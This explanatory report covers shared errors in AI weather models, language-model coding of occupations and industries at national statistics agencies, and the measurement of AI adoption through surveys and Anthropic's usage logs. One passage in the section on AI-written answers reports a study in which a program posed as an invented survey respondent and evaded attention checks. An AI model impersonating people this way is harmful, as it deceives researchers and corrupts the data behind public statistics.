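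ECMWF is also using machine learning to produce the reanalysis itself. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) notes that ERA5 has a known temperature bias in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, reports that ECMWF uses a neural network in ERA5's successor, ERA6, to correct temperature bias in the stratosphere before 2007. AI models that train on those years will learn partly from another model's corrections. ERA6 should still be a better record than ERA5. During Storm Egon in January 2017, instruments measured gusts of up to 40.6 metres per second, while the maximum is 38.7 in ERA6 and 32.7 in ERA5. ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027.

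Another approach, used by ECMWF's GraphDOP, is to skip reanalysis and learn to predict future observations directly from past ones, including satellite measurements (*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, 2025). *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the biases that AI models inherit from physical ones, but identifies sparse and uneven observations as a serious difficulty. So far such models have been useful mainly for shorter forecasts. They can also inherit errors from the instruments. If a satellite instrument reads 1°C too warm, a model trained on its data will learn to predict the wrong reading, and its predictions will appear accurate when checked against later data from the same instrument.

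### Errors in physical models and instruments

None of this is a reason to trust physical forecasts more than AI ones. ECMWF's physical model helps produce the analysis used to score it, so it also benefits from shared errors. Wessel and colleagues note that it does worse when scored against ERA5, which is why researchers often score each model against the data it was initialized from or trained on. This seems fair, but it makes each model look more accurate than it is, by an unknown amount that may differ between models.

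Observations sometimes have larger errors than the analysis, but they still rank forecasts correctly if their errors are independent of the forecasts' errors. ERA5, for example, assumes an error of 2°C for a thermometer. In the formula, a forecast with s_f = 1 checked against such a thermometer has an apparent squared error of 5 instead of the true 1. The thermometer adds the same 4 to every forecast's squared error, so the ranking stays the same, and anyone who knows the size of the instrument's error can subtract it. With a shared error, the correction would also require r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the truth.

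Statisticians have developed scores that allow for errors in the reference data, and *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) reviews some of them. Wessel and colleagues applied one to heat records, treating disagreements between ERA5 and the operational analysis as random errors. With this correction, the AI models beat the physical ensemble whichever dataset served as the truth. This supports the AI models more strongly, but the correction cannot account for errors that both datasets share.

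Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, want standard benchmarks to include real observations, but warn that interpreting those observations takes expertise many AI researchers lack. Reanalyses from other centres could also help. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* page lists some that the Japanese and Chinese weather services released in 2023. Because their physical models differ from ECMWF's, these reanalyses should share fewer errors with an AI model trained on ERA5, though they use many of the same instruments. Forecasts will remain hardest to check in places like the Ethiopian Highlands, which have few stations to correct the model or test the forecast.

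## Many agencies using the same language models and cloud companies

Nearly all the leading AI weather models were trained on one dataset, and language models are similarly trained on much of the same web text. Statistical agencies in many countries are now testing a small number of these language models on the same task, turning written answers into codes. As a result, agencies that share no staff, manuals or data could start making the same mistakes.

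Most of this work is still experimental. Engdahl estimates in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Official Statistics* that only 10 to 20 percent of the machine learning and AI models tested by statistical organisations reach robust production.

### What agencies outside the United States use

Insee, the French statistics agency, has already used language models to prepare a production system. European countries are moving to a new version of NACE, their industry classification, so Insee has to recode a business register with more than 14 million entries. According to Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025), 551 of the 732 old categories each correspond to exactly one new category, so Insee can convert them with a table. The other 181 split, two of them into 38 possible new categories each. About 1.4 million recent entries fell into split categories. Staff had recoded only about 27,000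 by hand, too few to train a classifier.

Insee therefore had language models recode the rest. In one design, a model received a firm's description of its activity, its old code and the new codes that experts had linked to the old one. It either chose a code or reported that the description was too vague. Insee combined the answers of several models, for example by majority vote, and used the hand-coded entries to measure accuracy. It then retrained its ordinary classifier on about 2 million records with new codes. The retrained classifier was about as accurate as the old one.

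The language models labeled the training data only once, but the classifier trained on those labels is meant for regular use, with the new classification fully in place in 2027. If most of the models made the same mistake, the majority vote put it in the training data, and the classifier could repeat it for years.

In Zambia, interviewers for the labour force survey assign occupation and industry codes themselves. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 1,000 answers that agency officials had coded separately. For each answer, a semantic search like the one the US Census Bureau tried found the 20 or so closest codes, and the language model chose one. The models gave the right occupation 60 to 63 percent of the time, and the interviewers 51 percent. For industry, the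 models were right 57 to 66 percent of the time, and the interviewers about 48 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, the only model in the study's first version, reached about 61 percent for occupation and 57 percent for industry.

These models run on their suppliers' computers, except for Llama, which anyone can download. The researchers hoped the agency would fully adopt the system by the end of 2025. The system could change the agency's statistics substantially. When the researchers recoded 7,701 workers from the 2022 survey with GPT-5 mini, the share of managers fell from 8.9 to 1.8 percent, and the share of service and sales workers rose from 27.7 to 32.8 percent.

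The UK's Office for National Statistics has built a prototype with the same design to assign industry codes. A small open model searches the index, and Google's Gemini-Pro picks the code. Data Science Campus, the office's research unit, found that the prototype agreed with clerks only marginally more often than a logistic regression did.

Statistics Norway wants to sort household purchases into about 300 categories. In its 2022 survey, a random forest was right 63 percent of the time, and its confidence scores were high enough for 38 percent of items to be coded automatically. The agency then tried several hundred items in the free version of ChatGPT, which was right about 90 percent of the time, similar to a human coder. But data protection rules prevent the agency from sending its survey data to ChatGPT, and the much smaller models it could run itself did worse. In a test on 600 scanned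 purchases, a search step picked ten categories for a language model to choose from. The right category was among the ten only 57 percent of the time, so the model could not have scored higher. By June 2026 larger models and better search had improved the results, according to *Large language models for COICOP classification in Norway's household budget survey* (2026), but the work was still exploratory.

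Statistics Netherlands tests only open models on its own computers, which have no connection to the internet. *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change* (Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel, 2025) reports trials on industry codes and on skills in job advertisements. None of the trials had reached production.

These agencies also work together. AIML4OS's *WP10 From text to code* describes a European project in which nine countries and four observers compare ways of assigning codes to text. France, Norway and the Netherlands are studying how language models can handle the NACE revision, while Norway, Poland and Austria are testing combining search with a language model. Cooperation saves each agency a lot of work, but it also spreads the same designs. The project does not impose a single system, so some variety should remain.

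### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues found that models shared wrong answers about 60 percent of the time on one question set. They also tested 349 openly available models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both erred on a question in this set, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Sharing a company or a base architecture each raised this rate by about 7 percentage points. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

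Company names don't reliably show which models make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

Random choice is a weak standard of comparison, however, because some questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, went back to the same two question sets with a method from educational testing. It assumes that

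P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for it, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Once the researchers allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked unrelated, because any question that all of those models got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added more varied models. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether the models get the same questions wrong because the models are alike or because the questions are hard.

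If two agencies' models assign the same wrong code to an answer, both published figures are wrong in the same direction whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy. An agency needs a better question if the answer is too vague for anyone to code, and a person to code it if only language models find it hard.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter standard than random choice. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They then estimated how often this would happen anyway, given the two models' error rates and how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. Their measure is

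κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

which is 0 if a pair agrees no more than expected and 1 at the maximum. It was about 0.14 for pairs whose answers to open-ended questions were most similar in meaning, and also for pairs whose answers were least similar. Shared errors therefore remain after allowing for tempting wrong answers, but they are much less common than the comparison with random choice suggests.

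### From exam questions to jobs and products

These percentages do not apply directly to statistical coding. An occupation coder chooses from hundreds of codes, though usually only a few are plausible, and often no answer is clearly right. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a language model on 36,062 job descriptions. The model matched the experts' code 42.6 percent of the time, but human coders agreed with one another only 51 to 56 percent of the time. Some apparent shared errors in such a test may be errors in the reference codes.

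More direct evidence comes from economic measurement, where Dell and Rambachan also report strong correlations between the errors of different models and prompts. In early tests in Zambia, Rossow and colleagues found that several models made the same mistakes. When a worker's job was "selling chicken", models often assumed the person worked at a chain restaurant, although a street seller is more likely in Zambia. Most models also failed on a brewer of kachasu, a distilled drink that is illegal there and so is not sold in ordinary shops. The researchers blame training data that came mostly from North America and Europe.

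They added these cases to the models' instructions, but an agency can do this only for mistakes it has found. The examples also show a weakness in adjusting for difficulty. A kachasu brewer is hard for language models to classify but probably easy for a Zambian clerk. An adjustment that estimates difficulty from models alone removes the shared errors that an agency needs to know about.

Three selected examples cannot show how common such errors are. All seven models scored within 2.4 percentage points of one another on occupations, but this is weak evidence that they made the same errors, since each could have been wrong about different people. However, all seven chose from candidate codes supplied by Google's search model, so they were all wrong whenever it left out the right code, and buying the final step from three companies does not prevent that.

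There is less evidence for products. Statistics Norway suspects that its search models were trained on text containing few Norwegian brand names. Models from other suppliers are likely to have the same gap for brands that rarely appear on the web.

### The same mistake in two countries

Suppose countries A and B each have a million workers. In each, 20,000 people have a new job overseeing AI agents that do office work, and they write "agent supervisor" on the survey. The correct code is computer operations technician. Both countries' statistical agencies use the same language model, which takes "agent" to mean a sales agent and codes all of them as sales supervisors. The last column shows what country B would have published if it had instead used clerks who made this mistake a quarter of the time.

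| Occupation | True number in each country | Country A, model | Country B, model | Country B, clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales supervisors | 30,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| Computer operations technicians | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

If both countries use the model, their figures match exactly in an international comparison. Both series also show sales supervision growing quickly, so each seems to confirm the other. If country B used clerks instead, the gap of 15,000 would give someone a reason to read the original answers. Even then, the gap might look like a real difference between the two economies, because the surveys cover different people and nobody can compare them case by case.

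In Zambia, recoding with GPT-5 mini increased the share of service workers and reduced manufacturing's share of employment from 9.4 to 7.7 percent. Rossow and colleagues suggest that the country may be becoming a service economy without manufacturing-led growth. They may be right, since the model was more accurate than the interviewers. But if neighbouring countries used the same model and saw the same shift, their figures would add little support for this interpretation, because the model could be making the same errors in each country.

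Adding more models would not settle the matter either. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without any restriction on how the models' errors depend on one another, their answers alone are consistent with any true share of a category from 0 to 100 percent, because the models could all be responding to something unrelated to the truth.

Outside evidence on accuracy narrows the range. Suppose a model puts a share w of workers in a category. It finds at least a share a of those who belong there and correctly excludes at least a share b of those who do not. The true share θ then satisfies

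(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

In the example, w is 5 percent. If checks show that a is at least 0.9 and b at least 0.97, the true share of sales supervisors is between 2.1 and 5.6 percent. The actual 3 percent is in this range, and the published 5 percent no longer looks certain. The agency cannot get a and b from another language model.

### Outages, retired models and lost access

Sharing a cloud company poses a different problem from sharing a model. The danger is that the agencies' work stops or their programs change. Two agencies that use unrelated methods do not start making the same errors when they both rent from Google, because a program assigns the same codes on rented servers as on an agency's own.

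An outage usually just delays the work. It could affect the figures if the release date is fixed and the agency has to code the remaining answers with a cruder backup program. Agencies that use the same company might all have to do this in the same month.

A changed or retired model is a greater threat to the figures. Dell and Rambachan note that companies often retire their models, and Rossow and colleagues warn that a hosted model may change without outsiders being able to inspect it. Rossow and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo in the first version of their paper, in June 2025, and by October they called it a legacy model. In their tests, GPT-5 mini was 8 percentage points more accurate on industry codes, so replacing GPT-4 Turbo with it would change the code of at least 8 percent of workers. The new codes would be better on average, but in a published series the change would look like a large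 movement of workers between industries.

The remedy is to code the same answers with the old and new models and publish the difference, as the US Census Bureau can do with its old autocoder. This works only while the old model is still available, and a public platform does not remove the risk of losing it. *WP12 LLM prototype A* (Engdahl, 2026) describes three prototypes that European agencies built on SSP-Cloud, a shared platform that Insee supports. The models on SSP-Cloud change regularly, so Engdahl advises users to fix the version or adapt their code.

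Governments can also cut off access to models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No statistical agency appears to have been relying on them. The Norwegian, Zambian and British trials used other companies' models, and Insee had done its relabelling in 2025.

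Still, a 19-day interruption would be long enough to disrupt a monthly survey. For an agency outside the United States, it would also mean that a foreign government's decision could delay its statistics. The UN principles protect agencies' choice of methods but cannot guarantee that a chosen method remains available.

### Open models and mixed suppliers

An agency that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers avoids most of these risks. Nobody else can change or withdraw its copy, and confidential answers stay inside the agency. But a model described as "self-hosted" may still run on a cloud company's computers. Statistics Norway manages its own models on a platform it rents from Google, so an outage of that platform would still stop its work.

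Open models can also be less accurate. In Zambia, Llama was almost as good as the best model at coding occupations, beating the interviewers by 9 percentage points compared with the best model's 12. For industries the gap was larger, with Llama ahead of the interviewers by 9 points and the best model by 17. Open models also fall quickly in general rankings. Ponsen and colleagues found that the best open model in December 2023 ranked seventh among all models and had dropped 90 places by the following June. However, they doubt that such rankings predict performance on an agency's own tasks, and a model that codes jobs well does not get worse at it when a better model appears.

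Some tasks don't need a large language model. The Bank for International Settlements worked with two central banks on a project that used AI only to turn product descriptions into lists of numbers. Ordinary classifiers then sorted the products into categories, with accuracy comparable to a language model's. Processing the whole database took five days and cost about €1,500.

Copies of an open model make the same mistakes even when agencies run them locally, and models with different names may have a common origin. NorskGPT, one of the models Statistics Norway tried, is a version of Llama 3 with further training in Norwegian. The US Census Bureau also built its autocoder on Llama. Further training on each country's own answers should make the two less alike, but some effects of Meta's original training probably remain. Models from separate companies can also be related, because developers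 sometimes train one model on another's output.

Using models from different suppliers helps somewhat, but the gain is small for the extra work. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. By the averaging formula, ten runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families to about 2.2.

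Agencies could do better by choosing models that measurably differ. Tieman and Markou compared models by how much a program could compress their texts together, since texts with common patterns take up less space, and adjusted for how often each character appeared. κ was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. This is an association across existing models, so selecting for difference may not produce the same reduction in a coding system.

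The most accurate models also tend to share the most errors, but picking a much worse model for the sake of variety would mean publishing worse figures. A mixed set of models is more useful for finding doubtful cases for a person to code than for confirming the cases on which the models agree. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overstated the scores of less accurate models, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. An agency that tests its autocoder against a newer language model may overstate the autocoder's accuracy in the same way.

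Classifiers trained on one country's own data may provide a better comparison. Langezaal and colleagues cite accuracies of 46 to 79 percent for such classifiers on data like their training data, but only 17 to 26 percent on other datasets. This makes them hard to share between countries, but also suggests that much of what they learn is local, including the habits of the clerks who supplied the examples. An agency that replaces its classifier with a language model could keep the old classifier and run both on the same answers every year. A clerk could then check the cases where the two disagree to find out which is wrong, or whether both are.

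## Surveys that ask businesses and people whether they use AI

Statistical agencies also have to measure how widely businesses and people use AI, most directly by asking them. In the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used it in the previous two weeks. But the estimate depends heavily on the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025 that put AI use at 18, 41 and 78 percent.

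### How the Census Bureau asks businesses

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers nearly all US nonfarm businesses with employees. Each year the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million from its register, generally taking the same percentage in each state and sector, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks. Two of the questions are whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months.

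Answering is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, when about 117,000 businesses replied. The bureau adjusts its weights for nonresponse by state, sector and size, but the top size class is 20 or more employees, so the weights cannot correct for a lower response rate among firms with 25,000 employees than among firms with 25.

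The published rate is the weighted share of businesses that answered yes, in which a bakery with three employees counts about as much as a national bank.

The table combines figures from the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), Goldschlag at the Economic Innovation Group (a think tank), and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the bureau's data.

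| Period | What the question asked about | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.8% |
| Start of 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 3 May 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.5% |
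| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

Reported AI use rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in less than eleven months, with no change in the question's wording, so the rise is good evidence that adoption is growing. Comparisons over longer periods are much harder because the wording changed twice.

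### Two changes to the question

Until the autumn of 2025, the bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements had no reason to say yes, and many businesses were in that position. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses with AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent), and that production is among the least common uses. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the reported rate of AI use rose by about seven percentage points.

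Very little of that jump was new adoption. The federal shutdown interrupted the survey for six weeks just before the question changed, so some businesses may have adopted AI between the last answers to the old question and the first answers to the new one. But Allen reports that the old series had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September. At that pace, six weeks would add about half a point.

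Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would not join the two series correctly, because the effect of the wording differed between industries. According to Allen, the reported rate rose by 10.6 points in professional services, an increase of 47 percent, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159 percent. These figures imply that professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI under the old question, and less than three times as likely under the new one.

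The second change came from a presidential order unrelated to measurement. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text and describes the aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of the technology. Since 19 October, the Census Bureau has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The bureau also replaced its examples, which had been technologies such as voice recognition, with uses such as "generative SI for marketing".

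In the first results, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering no fell from 65.8 to 61.9 percent, and yes from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. IBTimes UK cautions that nobody has established a link between the rise and the new name, but the new name is still the most likely explanation. About 20,000 businesses answer each round, so chance would almost never produce a rise of 4.3 points, and the "do not know" share had been 10 to 11 percent in late 2025. The new examples may also have contributed.

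The published adoption rate, which includes in its total the businesses that did not know whether they used AI, fell slightly that fortnight. But among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent.

Half a point is a small error, and the note about the former name probably kept it small. The reason for the change is more worrying. A government that promotes the technology chose a flattering name for it, and its statisticians had to use that name in the question. Under the UN's principles, agencies should choose their methods, including the wording of questions, on professional grounds.

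### Counting firms and counting workers

Surveys also differ in what they count. In a hypothetical economy, 10 percent of firms employ 50 percent of the workers. Of these large firms, 80 percent use AI, compared with 20 percent of the small ones. Half the workers at firms that use AI use it themselves, and a tenth of the workers at other firms use it on their own initiative.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
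|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% | 26% |
| Workers employed at firms that use AI | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% | 50% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% | 30% |

All three results are correct, and each could be called "the AI adoption rate". The real US economy is more lopsided than this. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives their AI adoption rate as 37 percent in spring 2026, when the rate for all businesses was just under 20 percent.

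The surveys that Allen compares each produce a different one of these measures:

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Adults aged 18 to 64, online | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

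Academic economists run the Real-Time Population Survey, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the survey of executives. Allen thinks the unit counted and the mix of firms in each sample explain much of the difference between the results.

Weighting by employment explains 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's figure for business AI use and the figure from the survey of executives. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the bureau's answers this way, the rate rose from 18 to 32 percent. The other 46 points must have other causes. Executives may know more about their firm's software than whoever fills in the Census form. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that the Census question, even in its broader form, may make respondents think only of substantial use.

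Some evidence suggests that executives count very light use as using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, in which 69 percent of the firms used AI. The executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

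Reported use also depends on the time period a question covers. The Real-Time Population Survey asks "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" without specifying a period (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). In November 2025, 41 percent of workers said yes, but only 35 percent had used generative AI in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day.

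Eurostat shows firms with at least ten employees a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. In 2025, 20 percent did. Under the old Census question, American firms seemed well behind European ones, even though American workers used AI more than Europeans did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that the question explains most of this discrepancy. European firms were five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production. If the same pattern held in the United States, the 7 percent of firms that used AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34 percent used it for any purpose.

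The new Census question tested this prediction and produced a rate of 17 percent. By then the old question was producing 10 percent, which implied 45 percent for all purposes, so the prediction was more than twice the measured rate. The wording clearly mattered, but the St. Louis Fed goes too far in calling the gap between firms and workers mostly illusory. Its best explanation for the remainder is Eurostat's list. A manager who reads "speech recognition" there may remember the firm's telephone system, while a general question about AI brings only chatbots to mind. Two special rounds of the Census survey with more detailed questions did find higher rates. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference to the American figure.

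### AI use in a 24-hour diary

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) plans to include questions about AI in its American Time Use Survey for two years, starting in January 2027. Respondents to this survey account for everything they did over 24 hours. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*, BLS wants to learn whether people have used AI tools, what tasks they use them for, how use varies between demographic and occupational groups, and how it relates to the time people spend on work, household activities, education and leisure. BLS still needed clearance from the White House budget office when it asked for public comments.

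With a yes-or-no question, someone who once asked a chatbot for a synonym counts the same as someone who works with one all day. The diary also records how people spend the rest of their day. If accountants who use AI work seven hours a day and other accountants work eight, BLS can see the difference and whether the AI users spend the extra hour on childcare or television. BLS describes this as the first federal survey to connect AI use with a detailed record of activities.

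Such a difference would not prove that AI saves time. Accountants may turn to AI because they are busy, so users could work longer hours than non-users even if AI shortened every task. Each person describes only one day, so researchers can't compare the same worker before and after starting to use AI. The survey also interviews only thousands of people, which leaves few in any one occupation. The presidential order also covers BLS, so its interviewers may have to ask about Super Intelligence.

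### What respondents know

Surveys have a great advantage over AI companies' customer records because they start from a defined population that includes non-users. This makes it possible to calculate the share that uses AI. Respondents' incentives are also fairly independent of the AI industry, since a shop owner filling in a Census form gains nothing from a high figure. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, warns that private companies' surveys may reflect the companies' interests, and sees this as a reason for the government to collect the data.

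Respondents' mistakes are a bigger problem than their incentives to misreport. A shop owner may use accounting software that sorts receipts with a model and not know it. Beech points out that workers may not know all the AI tools their employers have adopted. Allen gives such ignorance little weight in explaining the gaps between surveys, partly because most Census respondents who are unsure say so. But an owner who wrongly believes that the software contains no AI will answer "no", not "do not know". Surveys of workers and of firms both miss this kind of use, so the two could agree and still undercount it. The error will probably grow as vendors build AI into more ordinary products.

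Attitudes to AI can also distort the trend. Allen suggests that people may have been reluctant to admit using ChatGPT at work soon after it appeared, because companies were worried about security, but that senior leaders may now feel pressure to say they use AI. If so, the surveys understated adoption at first and overstate it now, and therefore exaggerate its growth.

Nine in ten businesses don't reply to the Census Bureau, which can bias its estimate of AI use. If 25 percent of respondents use AI but only 20 percent of nonrespondents do, the estimate is 4.5 percentage points too high. The weights correct only for differences in state, sector and size, but owners who readily fill in online forms may also be more willing to try new software than other owners of similar businesses.

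### Answers written by AI

AI can now fill in the questionnaires too. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answered online surveys while staying consistent with an invented person's age, education and earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

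That shows it is possible but not how often it happens. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34 percent of participants surveyed on a popular online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. These were real people getting help with their writing, which is much less harmful than an invented respondent. Self-reports also can't reveal invented respondents, because a program posing as a person can deny being a program.

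The danger of programs answering as people is greatest in open online panels, where people sign up themselves and earn money or rewards for each survey. One person with a suitable program could answer as hundreds of people. The Real-Time Population Survey recruits respondents through a commercial online panel, so it must rely on the panel company and its own checks to keep such programs out.

In a survey about AI use, this error is related to what the researchers want to measure. Suppose 30 percent of workers use AI and programs supply 5 percent of the answers. If all of the programs' answers report AI use, the survey's estimate is 33.5 percent. If the programs' share of answers doubles the next year, the estimate rises to 37 percent even though workers' use of AI has not changed. Even without invented respondents, people who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology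 than average, and weighting by age and education can only partly correct for that.

Official surveys usually choose their respondents from a list. The Census Bureau recruits the panel for its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey from its list of addresses, and it sends businesses an invitation with an access code. Nobody can add fake firms to the sample, because the bureau would not have invited them. But a busy owner who was invited could still have an AI agent fill in the questionnaire, and the agent would have to guess whether the business had used AI before.

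## AI companies' records of how their own products are used

AI companies can measure the use of their products from their own logs, without surveying people. Several publish statistics based on these logs, using an AI model to sort the conversations by the kind of work they involve. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does this regularly in the Anthropic Economic Index. Economists already use the index to estimate how strongly AI affects each occupation.

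### From a conversation to an occupation

The index relies on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, abilities and activities involved in each occupation. The current version covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). O\*NET also groups similar tasks into broader activities, such as editing documents.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude matched a million conversations from one week in December 2024 to occupational tasks. Suppose a man asks Claude to plan a week of low-salt meals for his father. A small version of Claude first decides whether the conversation could possibly involve an occupational task. Dietitians plan meals, so the answer is yes. Claude then chooses one of 12 broad groups of tasks, a narrower group within it, and a single O\*NET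 task within that, so it cannot reach the right task if it picks the wrong broad group.

Anthropic discards any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts, to protect privacy and reduce noise. It then totals the remaining conversations by occupation. When several occupations share a task, Anthropic divides the task's conversations equally among them, regardless of how many people work in each.

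When someone who isn't a dietitian asks an AI system for a meal plan, the conversation counts as AI use in dietitians' work. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this problem. About 23 percent of the conversations that passed their first check were not for work.

The 15-conversation minimum also affects the results. Handa and colleagues found that about 36 percent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. A task with 14 conversations counts as unused, but in a sample twice as large it would have about 28 and count as used, even if behaviour had not changed. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which applies a similar method to public conversations, adjusts the minimum for its smaller sample.

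### What the company controls

Anthropic decides what Claude can do and what it costs, which influences who uses it. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer occupations' share of consumer conversations rose from 28 percent in the first release to 36 percent in the third, after Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code, then fell to 32 percent by February 2026. Over the fourteen months to February 2026, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute such shifts mainly to changes in who used Claude and for what, rather than to better models.

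Handa and colleagues put the computer share in December 2024 at 37.2 percent rather than 28 percent, which would turn the rise into a slight fall. The figures differ probably because the two papers assign tasks to occupations differently.

The company also chooses what counts as one use. Anthropic counts each conversation as one use and assigns it one task. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT counts each message separately, using up to ten earlier messages as context. If a programmer sends 30 messages in one conversation to fix a program, that is one use in Anthropic's data and 30 in OpenAI's. Microsoft's study of Copilot, *Working with AI* (2025), also counts conversations but can assign several activities to each. To check whether heavy users distorted their results, Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations and found nearly the same pattern.

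AI companies decide what to release about how their products are used. Anthropic left business customers out of its first study and added their use in September 2025. Google has published a study of Gemini but not its task-level data, so outside researchers could not include Gemini in their comparisons. Outsiders also cannot rerun a company's classifier on private conversations.

### Ten measures of exposure

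Usage records can mislead if a platform's users differ from the workforce, if the company's own model misclassifies conversations, or if the company wants a particular result. Yin and Ogut's evidence mainly concerns the first problem. They tested whether estimates of AI's effect on employment change with the source of the conversations.

They used 13.1 million person-year observations of US wage and salary workers from 2015 to 2024. Their regression compares how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with higher and lower AI exposure, controlling for occupation, state, year and workers' characteristics. They ran it with ten measures of exposure. Some were simply shares of conversations. Others used Microsoft's score or the score from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which combines data from Claude conversations with ratings of what AI could do.

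The table shows seven of the ten. Each estimate is the change in the employment rate, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

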